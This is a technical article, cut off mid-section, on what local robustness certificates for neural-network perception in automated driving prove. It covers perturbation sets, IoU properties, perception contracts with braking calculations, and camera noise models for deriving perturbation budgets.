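# Local robustness certificates for driving perception networks: what they prove and what they add to a safety case

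## What a robustness certificate states and what a driving safety case needs

A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about how a neural network behaves near one input, which in automated driving is usually a camera image or a lidar scan (a cloud of distance measurements taken with laser pulses). It shows that the network's output stays acceptable for every altered version of that input in a set that an engineer has defined in advance. Tests can only sample this set, whereas the proof covers all of it. But the proof covers only the network's output, and whether the vehicle drives safely depends on much that happens after that.

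### From sensor data to objects

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a list of objects with their types and positions. A planner uses that list to choose a path and a speed, and a controller steers and brakes to follow them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) write the perception task as a function T that gives the correct output for each input. For camera-based detection, T maps an image to a set of bounding boxes, the rectangles that enclose objects. A trained detector is a function C that should approximate T. Any frame x for which C(x) differs from T(x) is a misperception.

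Nobody can write T down as a rule, so it exists only as labels that people or simulators have attached to particular images. An engineer can specify a braking routine by listing its states and the permitted moves between them, and the verification of ordinary software starts from a model of that kind. No comparable rule picks out the arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues say that developers prefer machine learning for perception because of this difficulty. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, stress how different such data-driven networks are from the models that software verification was developed for.

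In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety documentation for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. One requirement is that the detector shall identify pedestrians "irrespective of their upright pose with respect to the camera". A human reviewer can understand this, but no program can prove that the detector meets it, because the requirement does not specify which images it covers.

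Local robustness works around the lack of a specification by starting from a single image whose correct answer is known and requiring the network to keep giving that answer when the image changes slightly. The idea grew out of work on adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. These are inputs that an otherwise accurate network gets wrong after changes too small for people to notice. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard image in which turning one pixel green switches the classification of a traffic light from red to green, and Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection, lidar perception and lane segmentation. New attacks kept defeating defences tuned to known ones, which made proof attractive. Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier, in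 2017. Most of the work since has dealt with image classifiers, and work on detectors came later. *VerifIoU* (2024) bounded the box error of a runway detector. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, extended verification to the SSD and YOLOv3 designs, with one object per image. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, gave probabilistic guarantees against objects vanishing from the output. *LipSSD* (2026) still describes formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

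### The formal statement

Let f be the network, x the recorded input, S(x) the perturbation set (all the altered inputs that the certificate is to cover) and P the property that the output must keep. The certificate proves

$$\forall x' \in S(x): \; f(x') \text{ satisfies } P.$$

For one image of a pedestrian, this might read: "For every image that differs from this one by at most one grey level in any pixel value, the detector outputs a box labelled 'pedestrian', with a confidence of at least 0.5, that sufficiently overlaps the box a human annotator drew." The words "for every" cover a very large set of images. A colour image at the resolution of SMIRK's camera, 752 by 480 pixels, holds 1,082,880 values. If each value can stay the same or change by one level in either direction, the set contains up to 3 to the power 1,082,880 images, a number with more than 500,000 digits.

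The set in this example is a norm ball, which holds all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original. ε is the perturbation budget. The two common balls measure distance differently:

$$L_\infty:\ \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad L_2:\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon$$

L-infinity limits the largest change to any single value, and L2 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so budgets in the two norms are not comparable. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) uses an L2 budget of ε = 36/255 to chart progress on image benchmarks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That budget allows a change of 36 grey levels out of 255 if only one value changes, but only about 0.035 of a grey level per value if the change is spread evenly over the million values of a SMIRK-sized image. The green pixel on the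 traffic light looks like a tiny change, but it almost certainly lies outside any L-infinity ball of a few grey levels.

For a classifier, P requires the correct class to keep the highest score. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines local robustness this way for the L-infinity ball, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang do so for norm balls in general. Mangal and colleagues require only that the prediction stay the same as on the original input. Under their definition, a network that misses a pedestrian in the original image and under every perturbation is locally robust, so anyone who receives a certificate should check which definition it uses.

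Detectors need a richer property because a box can be slightly wrong. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size, shifted 10 pixels sideways, shares 3,000 pixels with it out of 5,000 covered, so the IoU is 0.6. If it is shifted 10 pixels downwards instead, the IoU is 0.82. Brückner and colleagues count a detection as correct if exactly one box remains after post-processing, its class matches, and its score and its IoU with the true box reach their respective thresholds. In one of their counterexamples, a perturbation of a runway image cuts the IoU from 0.89 to 0.11.

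The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier, and it returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier decides every case if given enough time, but the problem is NP-complete for deep networks, so the time needed can become impractical. An assessor can accept an incomplete verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", but a certificate from an unsound verifier is of little use. Randomized smoothing is a partial exception to the need for soundness. It builds a new predictor from the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input and certifies that predictor statistically, with a small stated probability that the certificate is wrong.

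A certificate at budget ε also doesn't show whether the decision would hold at a larger budget. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the largest budget at which the decision still holds the maximal safe radius. A proof at ε shows that this radius is at least ε, and a counterexample gives an upper bound on it.

### One input, a test set and a road

People often run together three claims that need quite different support.

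A certificate covers one input and its perturbation set. SMIRK's camera delivers ten frames a second. Between a certified frame and the next, the car and the pedestrian both move and pixels along every edge change by far more than a few grey levels, so the new frame lies outside the certified set and needs its own certificate.

Research papers more often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network both predicts correctly and holds a certificate for at a stated budget. Clean accuracy is the share it predicts correctly on unaltered inputs. If a network gets 930 of 1,000 test images right and the verifier certifies 600 of those, clean accuracy is 93% and certified accuracy is 60%. The other 330 correct images include both proven failures and cases the verifier could not settle, which certified accuracy does not separate. The certified share also depends on which images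 are counted. Brückner and colleagues, following common practice, drew 50 images per dataset from those the model already handled correctly. If a verifier certified 80% of such a sample for a network with 93% clean accuracy, certified accuracy would be about 74%.

Mangal and colleagues prove that if an attacker perturbs each input by at most ε, the network's expected accuracy cannot fall below its certified accuracy over the distribution from which the original inputs come. The theorem assumes that natural inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of a natural input. A test set only estimates the certified accuracy over that distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound they point to, with 50 independent images the true certified accuracy could be up to 17 percentage points below the measured one at 95% confidence.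 With 1,000 independent images, the margin is about 4 points. Consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, so 1,000 of them give a much less precise estimate.

A claim about driving is different again. Salay and colleagues take two examples from an earlier safety-case template. The vehicle-level claim is that there are at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The component-level claim is that the detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Nothing in the template connected the two numbers. Replacing the 87% with a certified accuracy would strengthen the component-level claim but still not connect it to the crash rate.

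### What a safety case asks of a component

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) cites the international standard's definition of the wider term "assurance case", which requires a top-level claim, a systematic argument, the evidence behind it and explicit assumptions. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the evidence, because a valid proof can rest on a false assumption.

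SMIRK's documentation starts with a requirement for the whole system, which must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian, and set requirements for the perception component to address them. These apply when the radar estimates that an object is less than four seconds from collision. The component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres, and locate them to within 50 centimetres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. All these requirements apply within a deliberately narrow operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive: rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with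 no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Component evidence supports claims at this lower level, such as test results, reviews of the training data or proofs about the network. The method that Borg and colleagues followed accepts both testing and formal verification of the model, and they chose testing because it was more mature for networks like theirs. A certificate could not have replaced their tests, because it does not measure how often the detector misses pedestrians, which is the rate the 7% limit applies to. It could have supported the narrower claim that, on the images examined, sensor noise up to a stated size will not make the detector miss a pedestrian it would otherwise detect. Their tests could check that claim only for a sample of the possible noise.

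### Five questions to ask of a certificate

Each step from the proof to a claim about safety on the road depends on an assumption that the proof does not establish. Five questions identify these assumptions for every kind of certificate, from pixel noise to patches on road signs.

1. Is the property the right one? *VerifIoU* ends with this question open for its own runway detector: at which distance should the detection be stable, and with which threshold? The YOLO benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a contest between verifiers, counts the property as proved if at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. That bears on a missed pedestrian. A detector could satisfy it while adding false boxes elsewhere in the image, and for SMIRK false boxes are the other hazard.

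2. Does the set contain real sensor variation? Mangal and colleagues set out the standing objection to norm balls. The balls understate the threat, because real attackers can do more than nudge pixels, and they overstate it, because nudging every pixel at will takes complete control of the input. Their reply is that robustness in a norm ball is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that nobody can define visual similarity in general precisely enough to certify it. This is a fair defence of the research. It does not show that a ball of two grey levels contains the noise of a particular camera at dusk, for which an engineer needs measurements.

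3. Does the proof hold for the network as deployed? To keep verification tractable, Brückner and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers of their detectors, which pass on the largest value in each small region, with layers that pass on the average. They report that ordinary performance survived the change, but the certificate belongs to the altered network and the vehicle would have to run that one. The competition's YOLO model has a much smaller backbone than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. With randomized smoothing, the vehicle must run the smoothed predictor. Arithmetic matters too: many proofs assume exact real numbers, while the onboard computer rounds, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) treats that difference as a problem in its own right.

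4. Do the certified inputs represent driving? SMIRK's images come from a simulator with eight pedestrian figures, in which every child is a boy and every road worker a man. A certificate on one of these images could be perfectly valid and have no bearing on a woman in a high-visibility jacket. Nor does a proof bridge the space between certified images. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that verification of learned detectors and pose estimators (networks that infer an object's position and orientation) reaches only local robustness. Anything wider has to come from sampling and statistics.

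5. What follows for the vehicle? Mangal and colleagues themselves call it a "relatively unexplored question" whether a robust model makes the larger system safe. Their evidence that it helps is indirect. In some studies, more accurate vision models led to stronger formal safety guarantees for the whole system, and models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust. That is a correlation, and it says little about any particular car. Salay and colleagues go at the question from the other end, by separating hazardous misperceptions from benign ones. A car waiting to turn left across traffic may come to no harm if its detector loses a distant vehicle, or a near one for a single frame. Several consecutive frames without the oncoming car can send it into the junction. They bound the resulting crash risk by multiplying how often the situation arises,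 how often the dangerous sequence of errors occurs in it, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. A robustness certificate can help with the middle factor, provided that someone has worked out which errors, over how many frames, the vehicle cannot tolerate.

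## Deriving the property to certify from the errors the vehicle can tolerate

Whoever asks for a certificate has to supply the property P, and the best guide to P is the vehicle's controller. P has to exclude the perception errors that would take the vehicle into an unsafe state, but it can allow the rest. A perception contract specifies a bound on perception error, over stated conditions, that suffices to prove the controlled vehicle safe. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) starts from a requirement on the whole vehicle, that the car must stay in its lane.

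### The contract and its two conditions

The vehicle has a state x, such as its position, speed and heading. A camera turns that state and the environment e (light, weather, road surface) into an image, and a network turns the image into an estimate of a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead. The controller g computes a steering or braking command from the estimate, and the vehicle's dynamics f give the next state. If o stands for the camera and the network together, one step of the loop is

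$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\; g(o(x_t, e))\big).$$

Engineers have f and g as equations or code that a program can analyse, but they have no such description of o, because nobody can write down how a low sun changes every pixel. A contract therefore replaces o with a map M from each state to a set of possible estimates. For a pedestrian 30 metres away, M might allow any estimate up to 33 metres.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of M:

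- Conformance: for every state and environment in the stated range, the real estimate o(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the estimate may be any member of M(x) at every step, the vehicle still never leaves the region that the safety requirement allows.

If both hold, and the stated range includes every state the vehicle can reach, the real vehicle is safe. The proof allows for the vehicle's actual estimate at each step, so it also covers the vehicle's actual path. A crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough to start with, so the requirement to include them all is not circular, though it may look that way.

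A very wide M makes conformance easy but correctness impossible, and a very narrow M does the opposite. Researchers prove correctness with program analysis or with reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach, but they only measure conformance on samples. Hsieh and colleagues say they do not attempt to prove conformance. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Sayan Mitra's team at the University of Illinois, which includes Hsieh and Li, managed "to prove the safety of lane-tracking capabilities". That proof is about a loop with M in place of the real network, so it applies to the car only as far as the network conforms to M.

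### A braking example

Take a car that approaches a stationary pedestrian at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Half a second passes between the frame that should trigger braking and the moment the brakes act, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². It stops after

$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 \text{ m}.$$

With perfect perception, the controller can wait to brake until the pedestrian is 26.25 m away. If the estimated distance can be 10% too long, the same controller might brake at a true distance of only 23.9 m, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 5.4 m/s. To prevent this, the engineer sets the controller to brake at an estimated distance of 1.1 × 26.25 m, or about 28.9 m.

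Missed detections cost distance too. At ten frames a second the car covers 1.5 m per frame, so each missed frame at the critical moment delays braking by 1.5 m. For speed v, delay τ, deceleration a, a frame interval Δt, a relative overestimate of at most η and at most k consecutive misses, the trigger has to be at

$$T = (1+\eta)\left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + k\,v\,\Delta t\right).$$

(The delay τ here includes the wait for the next frame.) One tolerated miss and a 10% overestimate give 30.5 m.

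The limit on misses doesn't fit M as defined, because M depends only on the current state. If M(x) includes "no detection" for every state x, the proof has to cover the case where the detector misses in every frame, which ends in a collision. The engineer must add a count of recent misses to the state, so that M can exclude another miss once the count reaches k. A certificate for a single frame therefore cannot establish this part of the contract alone.

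In another respect, the 10% contract is stricter than the car needs. If braking continues to a standstill once it has begun, an overestimate at 60 m does no harm. The estimate only has to drop to T by the time the pedestrian is 26.25 m away. So the frames that most need a certificate against overestimates are those recorded just before that distance, between roughly 26 and 30 m at this speed. At 70 km/h, the top speed in SMIRK's operating domain, the stopping distance grows to 41 m, so the critical frames are those recorded farther from the pedestrian.

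### What an IoU threshold permits in metres

Detector certificates usually concern IoU, so we have to translate the distance limit into a limit on IoU. Suppose the system infers distance from the height of the pedestrian's box. In a simple camera model, a person of height H at distance d appears h = FH/d pixels tall, where F is the focal length in pixels. If the detector draws a box of height ĥ instead, the estimated distance is FH/ĥ, and the ratio of estimated to true distance is h/ĥ.

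Suppose that the predicted box is the shorter one. The two boxes overlap in a rectangle of some width w, whose height is at most ĥ, so the shared area is at most ĥw. The true box is at least w wide, so the area they cover together is at least hw. The IoU is therefore at most ĥ/h. If the predicted box is the taller one, the same reasoning gives at most h/ĥ. Hence

$$\text{IoU} \ge t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \;\le\; \frac{\text{estimated distance}}{\text{true distance}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}.$$

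No tighter bound is possible, because two boxes of equal width, one inside the other, reach both limits. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian 26.25 m away can appear to be 52.5 m away. To keep the overestimate within 10%, the threshold must be at least 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The table gives the trigger distance for the car in the example.

| Consecutive misses tolerated | Exact distance | 10% overestimate (IoU ≥ 0.91) | Factor of two (IoU ≥ 0.5) |
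|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3 m | 28.9 m | 52.5 m |
| 1 | 27.8 m | 30.5 m | 55.5 m |
| 2 | 29.3 m | 32.2 m | 58.5 m |
| 5 | 33.8 m | 37.1 m | 67.5 m |

Setting the braking trigger at 52.5 m would not solve the problem, because an IoU of 0.5 also allows the detector to report half the true distance. The car might then brake for someone 105 m away.

SMIRK's requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 cm is much tighter. At 26.25 m, it allows the distance to be overestimated by at most 1.9%. By the same calculation, this would require an IoU of about 0.98, or a height error of less than two pixels on a box 100 pixels high.

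An IoU limit also excludes harmless errors. The box that sits 10 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of only 0.6, but its height and the distance are still correct. Where distance comes from box height, it is better to certify that at least one pedestrian box remains and that its height is at least 0.91h. The height condition is a simple inequality between the top and bottom edges of the box, and it excludes only boxes that are dangerously short, which make the pedestrian seem too far away. Adding an upper limit on the height would also limit needless braking. If the system instead infers distance from the point where the box meets the road, the quantity to certify is the position of the bottom edge.

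A certificate on the bounding box does not cover errors in the assumed height H. If the system assumes 1.7 m and the pedestrian is a child 1.2 m tall, it overestimates the distance by 42% even with a perfect box, and the certificate would still be valid.

### Lane keeping and landing

Hsieh and colleagues built a contract for a simulated electric vehicle on a straight road. The LaneNet network finds the lane markings, later steps convert them into a distance from the lane centre and a heading error, and a standard steering rule uses both. They ran LaneNet in many simulated states and conditions and fitted a piecewise linear function from true to estimated values, which became the centre of M. They then used the controller's code to compute which estimates would be unsafe in each state, and made M as large around its centre as safety permitted. CBMC, a program checker, confirmed that the loop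 with M in it stays in the lane.

This M is safe by construction, so the remaining question is how often LaneNet's estimates fall inside it. With narrow ranges of conditions and a finely divided state space, the share inside M exceeded 90% in some cases. It was low in other parts of the state space, which Hsieh and colleagues attributed to the strict condition they required at every step. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues later synthesised contracts for a lane-tracking vehicle and a crop-row robot, and report in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) that these generalise well to test images collected while the systems ran.

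Li and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with data and then checking safety, for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm uses them to compute the aircraft's position and orientation. The landing approach begins 2.3 km out and 120 m up, and the aircraft must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. The environment varies in ambient light and sun angle. Their method fits M to samples so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside it, then checks whether the loop with M stays in the boxes. If it doesn't, the method discards the lighting conditions with the largest errors, splits the set of starting states and tries again.

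For one set of starting positions, the procedure succeeded after 12 rounds. The researchers had asked for 90% conformance at 99.9% confidence, which requires about 34,500 samples by Hoeffding's inequality. They used 40,000 samples and measured 92.4% conformance. Discarding the conditions it did made sense. In one discarded region, the ambient light was close to normal, but glare from the sun hid the key points. Eight of ten simulated landings in discarded conditions violated the requirement.

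The theorem, though, assumes that M contains every estimate. Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings in the accepted conditions, and about 410 of some 30,000 estimates fell outside M, an average of 14 per landing. All 30 landings met the requirement, and only one left the computed reachable set. The violations did little harm in these simulations, but the proof does not guarantee that. Thirty successes in 30 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

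They also analysed a racing drone, for which conformance was only 72.4%, but twenty simulated flights stayed inside the computed set. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extended the method from staying inside a region to converging on a target in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. Their correctness condition requires a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that keeps falling along every path M allows. They use it to find the conditions in which the landing system remains stable.

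### What a local certificate could add

Each conformance sample checks whether the estimate fell inside M(x) in one state and one lighting condition. A local certificate would strengthen this check by showing that the estimate stays inside M(x) for every image in the perturbation set around the recorded one. For the braking car, the engineer would take a frame recorded at a known distance of 27 m and use a verifier to try to prove that the pedestrian's box keeps at least 0.91 of its correct height under any sensor noise in the set. A proof would rule out the possibility that noise in the set, whether random or chosen by an attacker, pushes a passing sample out of the contract.

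But no certificate can hold for a frame on which the network is already outside M, so the certified share of samples cannot exceed the measured conformance. Generalizing from the certified samples to other states and sun angles still requires statistical inference.

Hsieh and colleagues also object that local verification gives conservative results, because it has to account for adversarial inputs that may never occur in the physical world. An analysis of the whole system can take into account that a vehicle moves smoothly and can often tolerate an occasional wrong estimate. This argument is persuasive for random, isolated errors, but much weaker for a deliberate attack or any error that persists over many frames.

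Scale is the more immediate obstacle. Li and colleagues describe their landing and drone pipelines as "well beyond the capabilities of NN verification tools". A proof about the network that finds the runway's key points would also have to cover the geometric calculation that turns those points into a position.

### Acting on the range of possible states

A contract maps the true state to possible estimates, but a moving vehicle has only the estimate. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore learn an inverse perception contract, which takes the estimate and returns a set that contains the true state with high probability.

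Sun and colleagues tested the method on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. A small network, trained on 5,000 measurements, returned an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. If the ellipsoid was too large for the box, the quadcopter moved closer and measured again. It landed correctly in all ten trials, whereas the same procedure with a tiny fixed ellipsoid failed in nine. They also derive a statistical bound on how often the ellipsoid misses the pad. The flights are better evidence than this bound, which is probably too loose to be informative because it includes a term that grows with the ratio of network parameters to samples, and by their description the network has about 11,000 parameters.

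*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to cruise control and lane keeping in the CARLA driving simulator. YOLOv8 detects the car ahead, and LaneNet detects the lane. For each estimate, another network generates the states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. In the braking example, an estimate of 28.9 m could come from a pedestrian at 26.25 m, so the car would brake as if the pedestrian were at 26.25 m. This works like the shifted trigger, except that the margin can vary with the estimate.

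Miao and colleagues ran 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Every scenario was safe with perfect perception. With the real networks, the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, the true state at some point lay outside the set of candidate states. The safety theorem assumes that the true state is always in this set, but on test data it was there 91.2% of the time.

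A controller can also have the tolerance built in. A control barrier function b(x) is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and the controller may choose only commands u that stop b from falling too fast as it nears zero. Dean and colleagues (2021), whom Sun and colleagues cite among their predecessors, made this condition robust to measurement error. If x̂ is the estimated state and ḃ the rate of change of b, a measurement-robust control barrier function requires roughly

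$$\dot b(\hat x, u) - (m_1 + m_2\lVert u\rVert) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(b(\hat x)\big),$$

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The margins m₁ and m₂ grow with the largest possible estimation error and with how sharply the terms of the condition change from state to state. The method needs that largest error as an input. A perception contract could supply it, with the same doubt about conformance attached.

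### Probabilistic models and simulated cameras

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, accept that any bound on perception error will have exceptions. They divide the states into tiles, count how often each estimate occurs in each tile and put a confidence interval around each frequency. This gives an interval Markov decision process, a model whose transition probabilities are known only to within a range. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with those ranges. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. For a new environment, they use fresh data to calculate the confidence that the old model still applies.

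In a synthetic task, an agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. The guaranteed success rate was 69% from the farthest start. The bounds are loose. In one comparison, the guaranteed rate was 58%, but the agent succeeded in every simulated run. The bounds also depend heavily on tile size. In a separate check, reducing it from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guarantee from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same system. Peper and colleagues report a guarantee of 99.9% for a simulated car that must climb a hill, starting from two states that are both near the goal and at or close to top speed.

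The test for new environments worked well on large changes. Confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in unchanged conditions and zero in all ten shifted ones. The comparison left out smaller shifts, which were hard to label. These figures are medians over the tiles, so up to half the tiles may have lower confidence. The theorem covers the most conservative version, which uses the worst tile.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), comes closest to verifying the braking car with its network in the loop. The state is the car's speed and its distance to a stationary obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel camera image, and a second network sets the brakes 20 times a second. Since no equation describes the camera, a small generative network replaces it and renders an image for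 each distance and sun height. A verifier can then bound every step from state to image to braking command.

The researchers divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. With an older greyscale image generator, they verified 6,536 cells as safe and found collisions in the other 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. The previous best method had left 3,868 cells unresolved. With their own colour model, they verified 4,677 cells and found collisions in 3,498, leaving 1,825 unresolved after 550 GPU-hours. In about 32% of the grid, the car cannot stop in time even under full braking (7.93 m/s² in this model), so perception and control account for only a small part of the failures.

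The guarantee holds for the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely these resemble held-out simulator frames, but no proof connects the generator to the simulator or to a real camera. For the colour version, they also replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. The replacement's average distance error on held-out frames is 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the original.

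### Where composition fails

All of these arguments combine a claim about perception with a claim about control, and the combined argument can fail if errors persist over time. SMIRK may miss 7% of nearby pedestrians. If misses were independent from frame to frame, five in a row would occur about 1.7 times in a million, and the car in the example would almost never lose those 7.5 m. If instead the same 7% of pedestrians are missed in every frame, because of dark clothing or fog, the per-frame miss rate is still 7%, but the chance of five misses in a row is also 7%.

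Peper and colleagues sample the environment independently at every step, so their probabilities do not cover fog that lasts. Akinwande and colleagues also let the sun height change freely between steps, but they verify the worst case over every possible sequence, including those in which it stays constant. Allowing free changes makes their result more cautious, whereas assuming independence in a probabilistic model can make the result too optimistic. Ordinary perception contracts are also cautious, provided that conformance is complete. When conformance is only 92%, it matters a great deal whether the other 8% is scattered or comes all at once.

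Tracking causes a different difficulty. Most driving systems merge detections over several frames into tracks, so the estimate depends on the past as well as on the current state and environment, but the contract definition doesn't include that history. Li and colleagues had this problem with their drone, whose position filter uses earlier images. They collected the samples along the planned flight path, so the contract applies only to similar flights. A tracker can make the vehicle safer than the detector alone would, by maintaining a track when the detector misses an object in one frame. It can also add delay. If it waits for two further detections before it confirms a pedestrian, the car in the example travels another 3 m. A certificate for the detector covers neither effect. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes that each learned component should have a contract for each driving situation, and that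 guarantees about perception should serve as evidence for the assumptions of the components after it. It evaluates only single components and leaves their composition to future work.

Finally, the vehicle can leave the conditions for which the contract was fitted even if its surroundings stay the same. Sun and colleagues trained their inverse contract with one setting of the camera's image buffer, and at that setting the true position fell outside the predicted set in 0.19% of measurements. When they lengthened the buffer, so that images reached the quadcopter later, the rate rose to 11.05%, although the camera, landing pad and room were the same.

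## Deriving the perturbation budget from sensor noise

The engineer in the braking example wants to prove that a pedestrian's box keeps 0.91 of its height under any sensor noise in the perturbation set, so someone has to decide how much noise the set should include. Researchers usually adopt a customary budget so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for example, gives sensor noise as a reason to verify networks but takes its L-infinity norm from previous research. This works for comparing verifiers, but a safety argument needs a number measured on the vehicle's own sensor. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) describes the budget as an interface between two design tasks, which are building a network that tolerates errors up to ε and keeping sensor errors below that limit.

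### Noise in the raw camera signal

A pixel converts light into electrons, and the camera's electronics amplify the charge and round it to a whole number, the grey value. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, models this process in its Standard 1288 with three sources of noise. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects μₑ electrons on average, the number varies from frame to frame with variance μₑ. This is photon noise, and it grows with brightness. The readout circuits add Gaussian read noise with variance σ_d², and rounding adds quantisation noise with variance 1/12. If K is the gain in grey levels per electron, the variance of the grey value is

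$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2(\mu_e + \sigma_d^2) + \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

The combined model of photon and read noise is usually called the Poisson-Gaussian model (*SNIC*, 2025). *SNIC* notes that researchers typically take its parameters from profiles stored in raw image files because a full calibration is laborious. A full calibration is worth the effort for a safety case.

In EMVA's procedure, the engineer points the camera at a uniform light source, takes two images at the same exposure and subtracts one from the other. The subtraction cancels fixed differences between pixels, and half the variance of the difference image is the noise variance. The engineer repeats this at many exposures and plots variance against mean brightness. The points should lie on a straight line whose slope is K and whose intercept gives the read noise. With a one-megapixel sensor, each variance estimate has a standard error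 of only 0.14%.

*Rawgment* (2022) computes the mean and variance of each pixel over time from bursts of raw images of a colour chart, without the special light source. It pools the colour channels because their noise barely differed, whereas *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) calibrates every channel separately at each sensitivity setting. The 2026 paper also notes that cameras use more sensitivity settings in practice than anyone calibrates, so some values must be interpolated.

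Cameras in cars are also exposed to heat and extreme contrast. The current that leaks through a pixel in darkness depends strongly on temperature, so a calibration at room temperature may understate the noise of a camera behind a hot windscreen. *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (Skorka and Romanczyk, 2022) describes tests adapted to the fisheye lenses, high-dynamic-range data and extended temperature range of automotive cameras. The engineering association IEEE (2025) has since published the resulting standard for automotive image quality.

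### What the image processor does to the noise

A network rarely receives the raw signal. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes the usual processing chain, in which a dedicated chip removes noise, reconstructs colour, adjusts tones and compresses the image. Each of these steps alters the noise.

Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only one colour. Colour reconstruction, or demosaicing, interpolates the two missing values from neighbouring pixels, so an error in one measurement spreads to several values. In *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024) added independent noise of 20 grey levels to raw images and measured the noise after demosaicing. The correlation between neighbouring red values rose from about zero to between 0.13 and 0.43, depending on the algorithm. The overall error fell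 slightly, to 17 or 18 grey levels, but the noise in the direction in which red, green and blue all brighten together grew by a factor of 1.27 to 1.56.

*Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (Bammey, Nikoukhah et al., 2021) follows the noise of a Canon camera through the later steps. White balance multiplies each colour channel by a constant greater than one, which amplifies the noise. Gamma correction, a simple form of tone mapping, stretches the dark tones and compresses the bright ones, after which the noise no longer rises steadily with brightness. JPEG compression removes fine detail and some noise with it. It can also increase the correlation between colour channels. For a camera at a very high sensitivity setting, *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) reports a correlation of about 0.002 in raw data and 0.5 in JPEG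 images.

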